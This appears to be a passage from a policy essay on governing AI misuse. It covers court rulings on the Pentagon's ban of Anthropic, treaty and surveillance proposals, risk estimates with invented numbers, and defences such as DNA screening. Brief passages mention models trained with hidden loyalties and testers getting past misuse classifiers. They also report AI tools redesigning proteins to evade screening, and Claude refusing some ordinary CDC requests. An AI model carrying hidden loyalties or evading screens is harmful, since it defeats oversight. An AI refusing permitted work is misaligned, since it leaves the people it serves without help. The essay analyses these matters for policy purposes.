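The California court found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not "trust" Anthropic. The court found this hard to believe because Hegseth had just proposed treating the company as essential to national security.

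In Washington, the majority held that a company "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that this reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked.

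The second ruling keeps in force the ban on Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

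The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, so it is odd for a private company to decide how an army may fight. The California court accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Neither court's ruling settles whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could set limits that bind every agency and supplier. Until it does, a company's contract restrains the government only if no equally good supplier will sell without the restriction.

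The appeals ruling could also weaken safeguards against ordinary misuse, because developers train models to refuse terrorists in much the same way. Those refusals sometimes stop officials too. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company might have given in, but the appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported value had passed $900 billion.

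### Whether controls concentrate power or spread it

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty but expect an unregulated race to concentrate power more. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and the few people who controlled it could gain economic and military power that nobody could challenge. A halt would prevent this and allow time to set up better institutions. They note that the United States already inspects nuclear sites, restricts nuclear publications and conducts extensive surveillance. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as protections against abuse.

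This reply is persuasive to someone who expects an obedient superintelligence soon, but less so to someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, because the new powers over researchers would start immediately. The treaty's structure is also a concern. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members, and MIRI wants few countries to be able to change the rules so that the council can act quickly.

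Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, makes a similar objection to Plan A. He argues that the state has enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has, and that the plan gives governments the tools for "deep repression and control". In his view, the plan's inspections would catch a country that broke the agreement but would not stop a government from abusing its powers. He prefers trial and error and competing institutions, but accepts precautions against a few risks, such as biological ones.

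*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that Krier seriously misrepresents the plan, which proposes no central planner or nationalisation. Under the plan, more companies and countries would have frontier AI, and anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban. The response also argues that a president can already take over a company's work with the Defense Production Act or stop its sales with export controls. The monitoring devices would therefore mainly let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can already see.

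Krier misstated parts of the plan, but some of the dispute is a disagreement about its effects. After readers objected, the authors softened their reply and withdrew two of their charges of misrepresentation, including one about his remark that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to allow. One author also conceded that the plan involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

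The events of 2026 support the claim about existing powers. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and the government used export controls to take Fable offline. But Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court, and it won one of its two cases. If a device is always connected, officials don't have to make a demand that a company can refuse.

Astral Codex Ten argues that critics exaggerate, because chip factories and buyers would register and accept inspections much as food producers do. The comparison is fair for chip tracking, which reveals little about people's private lives. It is less convincing for devices that can read what people ask an AI, because those questions can reveal personal information that food inspections don't, such as a person's politics.

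A commenter on 1a3orn's critique argues that any plan that spreads power can be altered slightly so that those who carry it out keep the power. If Washington and Beijing can agree on Plan A, they can also agree on Plan A without its privacy rules. In reply to 1a3orn, a Plan A author said that this danger affects the other plans too, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use and without its ban on open weights. If so, Plan A should include those changes, because they would remove much of the objection while barely affecting its main aims. However, the ban on open weights is also meant to prevent misuse, so a regime without it would still need a threshold for the most dangerous models.

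### How much surveillance the prevention of mass harm could justify

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this question in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white or grey, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. His argument has four steps:

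1. Technology may eventually allow a small group to devastate civilisation.
2. Among billions of people, a few would want to do so.
3. Police cannot reliably stop such people in advance, and countries cannot reliably act together.
4. Devastation is therefore extremely likely unless policing or global government becomes far more effective, or people's motives change.

In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for signs of an attack, and officers step in. He does not recommend building this system. He warns that merely having it ready would create a risk of tyranny, which has to be weighed against the danger the system would prevent.

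Bostrom's argument applies to much larger disasters than most of the evidence on AI misuse describes. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today. The typical epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million, nearly 500 times fewer. The worst epidemics could be far larger, but nobody knows how likely they are.

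A rough calculation shows how easily the cost of surveillance could exceed its benefit. Righetti's central figures imply about 26,000 expected deaths a year if everyone had a capable AI without safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that total surveillance prevented all of them but made it more likely that a tyranny would kill 20 million people. The increase in the yearly chance of tyranny that would cancel the benefit is:

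26,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.13 per cent

Nobody could show that such a system added less risk than that, and the figure leaves out the survivors' loss of freedom. Narrower checks, such as screening orders for dangerous materials, would prevent some of the same deaths without giving anyone a record of people's private lives.

Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), object that the school of thought Bostrom belongs to promotes dangerous remedies and gives too little attention to the abuse of exceptional powers. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) accepts much of Bostrom's framework but argues that civilisation may also become fragile because its technology is so complex. Watching individuals would do little to prevent that. 1a3orn asks Plan A's supporters to name a justified case of comparably universal oversight in history. Bostrom could answer that no earlier technology was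 a black ball, but a government would then need strong evidence that a new technology is one.

### Testing the remedies

Total research transparency would make it riskier to train hidden loyalties into a model, but most of the training data would stay in Plan A's sealed database, where data used to train a loyalty could go unnoticed. AI systems could search the database, but an investigator would need to know that those systems had no hidden loyalties themselves. Outside experts should therefore also be able to examine the model's weights at the secure site. Training records would not show how executives used a model, even one without hidden loyalties. A company would have to record its executives' use as strictly as its customers' and give those records to an outsider whom the executives could not dismiss.

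Having several companies gives customers a choice and lets them use one company's model to check another's. It gives less protection against a government, because the government can also change suppliers, as Hegseth's remark about other vendors illustrates. A government can also put pressure on every company in its territory at once, so spreading AI across several countries matters more than having more companies in one.

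Rival inspectors have a strong reason to expose a hidden loyalty that could be used against their own country, but much less reason to protect the other country's citizens from surveillance. Both governments might prefer to keep quiet about each other's abuses. 1a3orn notes that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop a country from leaving the agreement but none to make either government keep its promises about privacy. Giving smaller countries their own inspectors, with the right to publish what they find, would make collusion harder.

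Courts can stop an abuse, but they are slow and often defer to governments on national security. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the ban. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss for one company against interference with the military during a conflict. The final California ruling came six months after the ban, and an AI-assisted seizure of power might be over sooner. Courts would help more if officials needed a judge's approval before reading a conversation or ordering a change to a model. This would offer little protection in China, where the Communist Party controls the courts.

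Whistleblowers can reveal what official records leave out, and the Institute for Progress wants Congress to protect them. Whistleblowers also need someone to report to who does not answer to the person they accuse. An employee who accuses an executive could go to a regulator, but an official who accuses a minister would need a legislature or court cleared to hear secret evidence. Some AI workers have already been willing to oppose the government openly, as when employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. But if AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will see abuses.

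The most direct protection against surveillance is to limit what inspectors collect. In Cankaya's design, inspectors receive hashes and agreed answers, which would be enough to check most limits on training. Detecting forbidden uses as well would require software that examines what people ask. It would be safer to leave that task to providers and to require a court order before officials see a conversation.

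Technical limits are better than promises, because the equipment may outlast the agreement. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that its deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. After a collapse, a government could keep any device installed on its territory. If the device can produce only hashes, officials would have to replace it before they could read anyone's messages, and the companies' engineers might notice. Interviews with researchers need similar limits, such as a published list of questions, a lawyer in the room and a date for destroying the notes.

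## Estimating the remaining risk and preparing for attacks

Some misuse will go undetected because inspectors are limited in what they may see, and every other safeguard has gaps too. Residual risk is the risk of serious misuse that remains when all the chosen measures are in place. Regulators need a rough estimate of it to judge whether the measures are good enough. They also need defences against the attacks that get through.

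### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

Expected harm per year = attackers × chance that a route is open × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The first number is how many people or groups capable of a serious attempt make one that year. The last is the harm that remains after defences such as vaccines have taken effect.

For the second number, suppose that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting a dangerous capability from a hosted model, 2 per cent from stolen weights, 30 per cent from an open-weight model, 1 per cent by training a model and 2 per cent through an insider. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five routes are closed is:

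0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.63

At least one route is therefore open about 37 per cent of the time. Halving the hosted figure lowers this to about 35 per cent, while halving the open-weight figure lowers it to about 23 per cent. Better filters on hosted models may be easier to build, but on these numbers they would reduce the total only slightly.

An attacker with no route to AI may still succeed, so the estimate has to include attacks without it. Suppose there are ten attackers a year. Each has a 2 per cent chance of success with AI and a 0.5 per cent chance without it, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people:

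10 × (0.37 × 0.02 + 0.63 × 0.005) × 10,000 ≈ 1,050 deaths a year

| Change | Chance that a route is open | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1,050 |
| Halve the hosted figure | 35% | 1,030 |
| Halve the open-weight figure | 23% | 850 |
| Close all five routes | 0% | 500 |
| Halve the deaths per attack | 37% | 530 |

In this example, halving the deaths per attack would reduce expected deaths almost as much as closing every route, which no regime could manage. But this depends on how much AI helps attackers. If attackers without AI had only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, closing every route would cut expected deaths from about 800 to 100, while halving the deaths per attack would cut them to 400. Uplift trials measure how much AI helps, so they help regulators decide how to divide money between controlling AI and preparing for attacks.

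### When the routes are not independent

Assuming that the routes are independent makes little difference to the 37 per cent total. If everyone who had another route could also use an open-weight model, the total would be 30 per cent. If nobody had more than one route, it would be 40 per cent. But overlap matters a lot when regulators compare safeguards, because in the first case better filters on hosted models would not lower the total.

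One failure can also open another route, for example when a thief publishes stolen weights.

Attackers' chances are also linked, because a single release could give all of them a suitable open-weight model. If ten attackers each had an independent 30% chance of having such a model in a given year, about three would have one in a typical year. If a single release instead gave it to all ten in three years out of ten, the average would be the same, but several attacks could come at once and overwhelm hospitals or repair teams that might have coped with one.

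Regulators should also do the calculation separately for each kind of attacker. An estimate of a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights is probably too low for a leading state and too high for a lone individual.

### How a slowdown's length changes the risk

A slowdown gives people more time to build defences, but it can lengthen the period in which attackers use a particular capability. If today's models created a 1 per cent chance of a serious attack each year, the chance of at least one attack over ten years would be about 10 per cent. If better defences cut the annual chance by a fifth each year, the ten-year chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

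Without a slowdown, attackers would get better models, but so would the people who repair software and design vaccines. A halt keeps better models from both groups, while old public models become cheaper to run. A halt therefore reduces misuse most when governments use the time to build defences. Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to want at least several years to deal with misuse and other problems, even if researchers quickly learned to keep AI under control.

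An agreement could also collapse before the defences are ready. Plan A estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, which implies about 28 per cent within five if the yearly risk is constant. A defence that takes five years to build would then have more than a one in four chance of being ready too late.

If a treaty collapsed, inspectors would leave, governments might stop warning each other about attackers, and companies would be under pressure to release models they had held back. Countries would still have their AI chips under MIRI's draft treaty, so Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that abandoned it might advance its AI quickly. Scrapping the chips and the industry that makes them could delay that country by a decade or more, but the public would lose the use of existing AI.

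Plan A calls for destroying computing capacity built after the agreement if the agreement breaks down. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China could each hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. They could also build the data centres abroad, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada, where they could be destroyed without bloodshed. This would slow a new race to train models but do less to prevent misuse, because people could still run finished models on the remaining chips.

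### The Munich exercise

Some defences work whether or not an agreement survives, and in two sets of exercises officials and experts were asked which they would want. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, ran one with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes how 14 senior figures from government, industry and research responded to a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, an extremist group with trained virologists poses as a biotechnology company, engineers a virus with the help of AI and releases it in several cities.

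| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 |
| 14 August 2027 | 857 million | 60 million |

The participants then acted as an international commission and judged several ways to prevent a repeat. They preferred managed access, in which people must show a legitimate purpose before they can use powerful biological design tools. They rated it moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science if governments and developers set it up well. They also supported incentives, such as making research grants conditional on biosecurity.

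They were less confident about software that checks a design tool's output for dangerous results. Most thought it would be valuable but hard to build, and one said that the existing tools "aren't very good". Nobody wanted to wait and see, but the group had little interest in new treaties or institutions, even though it thought that the World Health Organization and the Biological Weapons Convention lacked the expertise to keep up with AI.

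### RAND's ten sessions

RAND's exercises were larger, with 119 participants, including senior American officials, across ten sessions (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The participants ranked better disease surveillance and early warning as the most important need. They also proposed closer monitoring of who was acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Their other recommendations depended on how they answered four disputed questions:

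- Does AI merely strengthen existing biological threats, or does it change them fundamentally?
- Should governments restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers?
- What should trigger retaliation or escalation?
- How much scientific and commercial progress should a country give up for security?

The second question is whether to control models for everyone or watch dangerous people. Even 119 informed people did not settle it, which suggests that a regime should expect the same argument during a real crisis.

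### What exercises cannot show

Neither exercise is evidence of how likely an attack is, because the designers decided in advance that the virus would exist and spread. The Munich participants called their scenario plausible, but nobody tested whether a group like the fictional one could make the virus. Several participants stressed that getting equipment and learning practical laboratory skills would still be hard.

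The scenario can also influence the answers. Surveillance is an obvious priority for people told that a virus is already spreading, and it works whether the release was deliberate or accidental. A scenario that began with a suspicious DNA order might have led participants to rank screening first. The choice of participants matters too. Two of the 14 in Munich worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, so they knew the subject well but also had a commercial interest in how it is regulated.

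Exercises are better at revealing missing information and confusion about who decides than at predicting attacks. Girven, one of RAND's authors, says the series aims to improve preparedness rather than to predict. A government could learn more from an exercise by changing its plans, repeating the exercise, and measuring whether decisions came faster.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A malicious design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, then investigate the customer if they find a match. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that many American companies do this under rules agreed within the industry. Gammack, whose company sells DNA, wants the law to require these checks, because a supplier that skips them saves money and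 may win the order.

On 5 November 2026 the American government made screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory for part of the market. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

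Experts quoted by 王 welcome the policy but point out large gaps. It does not cover researchers without federal money or apply outside the United States. It covers new benchtop machines, but only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in laboratories. The government has assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology to make the policy work but has not given it enough money. Screening also does not address methods of altering a pathogen that don't require made-to-order DNA.

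Congress could close the first gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill introduced in January that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to conduct screening, whoever their customers are. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to act now that the text exists. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in calling for such a law in an open letter, presented in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). At the time, Fortune (2026) described the bill as moving slowly.

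An American law could also affect companies abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. This would give little protection against a supplier that sells only in its own country. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives.

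Even compulsory screening can miss a new design. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) cites research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs failed to detect them. The remedy is to check what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. An American standard was due to add this check on 13 October 2026, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported 11 days earlier that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised companies.

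*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a test order and 28 per cent might fill it. This is why Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weak.

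### Detecting an outbreak and protecting people from it

In the Munich scenario, cases doubled about every ten days between the first two dates. If doctors had recognised the outbreak ten days earlier, governments would have started their response with about half as many infections. A system for detecting outbreaks would provide this large benefit even if nobody knew who made the virus or how.

An early-warning system would have to detect pathogens that nobody is looking for. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) considers a virus that infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. To detect it, the paper recommends reading 145 billion short pieces of genetic material a day from aircraft wastewater at ten large international airports, and 16 million longer pieces a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers.

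The United States does not yet have an early-warning system that combines all its sources of information. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense describes human, animal and plant health data as fragmented, and calls for investment in AI that could find unusual patterns across them. It also wants better ways to distinguish natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. A government that can trace an attack can threaten to punish the attacker, which may deter other states.

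Vaccines take longer. In the Munich scenario, distribution began about 13 months after the outbreak was detected, even with AI speeding up the work, and nearly all the recorded deaths came after the first month. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promises to help trusted scientists develop vaccines and treatments faster, but sets no target for how much faster. It acknowledges that progress in biology also depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinical systems. Governments could shorten manufacturing and clinical testing by paying for factories and preparing trials before an outbreak.

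Until a vaccine arrives, equipment that blocks any airborne pathogen can reduce infections. Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling reusable respirators for everyone in vital jobs, and enough air-cleaning equipment for their workplaces. A government can buy both in advance, because neither has to match a particular virus. A pathogen that also persisted in the environment might require sealed suits and shelters supplied with filtered air. Patel and colleagues want researchers to build and test prototypes of those shelters.

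They conclude that physical defences against three near-worst-case pandemics are plausible, but they assume that officials act quickly and most people cooperate. Their result is good evidence that the equipment could work, but it doesn't show how many people would wear it or for how long. A government could run drills to partly answer that.

### Repairing software and limiting the damage

By November 2026, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12 per cent of the flaws it had reported in open-source software, and operators still have to install each fix. A power company may delay an update for months because it cannot easily switch off the equipment.

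The campaign group PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* argues that attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must find them all. This is true of getting in, but an intruder may then need to reach other machines without being noticed, and defenders can stop the attack at any of those steps.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes AI models that learn a power grid's normal behaviour and flag unusual activity before equipment is damaged. Operators would need to test how often such a model raises false alarms, since needlessly shutting down a substation also causes harm. Hospitals can take simpler precautions, such as keeping offline copies of their records and practising how to work on paper, so that they can keep treating patients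 while engineers restore their systems.

### Whether defence can keep up with attack

Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation will be enough. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. They have in mind biological weapons and entirely new kinds of technology that superintelligence might create, such as advanced nanotechnology.

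The opposing view is that societies should mainly make themselves harder to hurt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society builds resilience. It concedes that attackers can use a new tool without going through the slow adoption process that organisations face. A hospital, for example, has to find money, test a product and train its staff before it benefits.

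*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that whether AI favours attack or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. One participant in the Munich exercise suggested that AI would help small groups most with attack and states most with defence. States already have experts who could make weapons, but they could use AI to improve surveillance and vaccines. If so, both sides of the debate are partly right, since more groups could attack while each attack did less damage.

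The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million without a noticeable rise in biological attacks, which gives the optimists some support. But reading DNA was never the hardest part of making a biological weapon, and so few groups have tried to make one that a small change in their chances of success would be hard to see.

MIRI's claim is difficult to refute because a single technology that can't be defended against would make it true, and that technology may not exist yet. For pandemics, the work by Patel and colleagues is evidence against the claim, since respirators and clean air might protect people even from a virus that no vaccine can stop. The work is much weaker evidence that countries will be ready. They would have to put these defences in place, not just recommend them, to offset the risk from a model that people can already download.

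Making defence cheaper may not be enough either. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* accepts that speeding up defensive technology would do some good, but doubts that many of the inventions described as defensive would make catastrophic conflict less common. An attacker may respond to a strong defence by choosing a different target.

The best response depends on how long defenses take to build and how long a model can be restricted. If operators need three years to secure a water system and attackers will have a suitable model in one, restricting the model for two more years would give the operators enough time. If the restriction can last only six months, they need a temporary protection, such as disconnecting the system's controls from the internet. Adaptation is therefore the main remedy when people can prepare for an attack in time, and controls on AI are most valuable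 when they cannot.

### Signs that a regime is failing

A period without attacks is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were 5 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 60 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 90 per cent. Regulators therefore need to watch for failures that precede an attack.

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
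| Suppliers fill more test orders for dangerous DNA | Screening has fallen behind new designs, or companies are skipping it |
| Open-weight models match restricted ones sooner | Restrictions give defenders less time than planned |
| Testers need less time to get past misuse classifiers | Attackers may be getting through too |
| A private model turns up outside its approved sites | Someone has stolen the weights, and other models may be at risk |
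| Inspectors cannot find registered chips, or wait longer for access | A government or company may be preparing to cheat or leave |
| Reported software flaws increase faster than repairs | Time gained by the slowdown is not reaching maintainers |
| Drills detect a simulated outbreak later than before | Surveillance has lost staff, money or cooperation |
| Governments renew emergency powers without publishing evidence | The controls may be serving another purpose |

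If an AI company bans fewer accounts for misuse, there may be fewer attackers, or the company may be missing more of them. Testers who pose as malicious customers can help the regulator tell which is true, because it knows how many testers the company should have caught.

The regulator should decide in advance how it will respond to each sign. For example, if fewer than 90 per cent of the suppliers that screen orders catch the test ones, it could bar those that fail from filling certain orders until they pass. If open-weight models are catching up faster than expected, it could bring forward spending on repairs and respirators. People who do not run the programme should collect the figures, since officials whose budgets depend on its success have a reason to explain away bad results.
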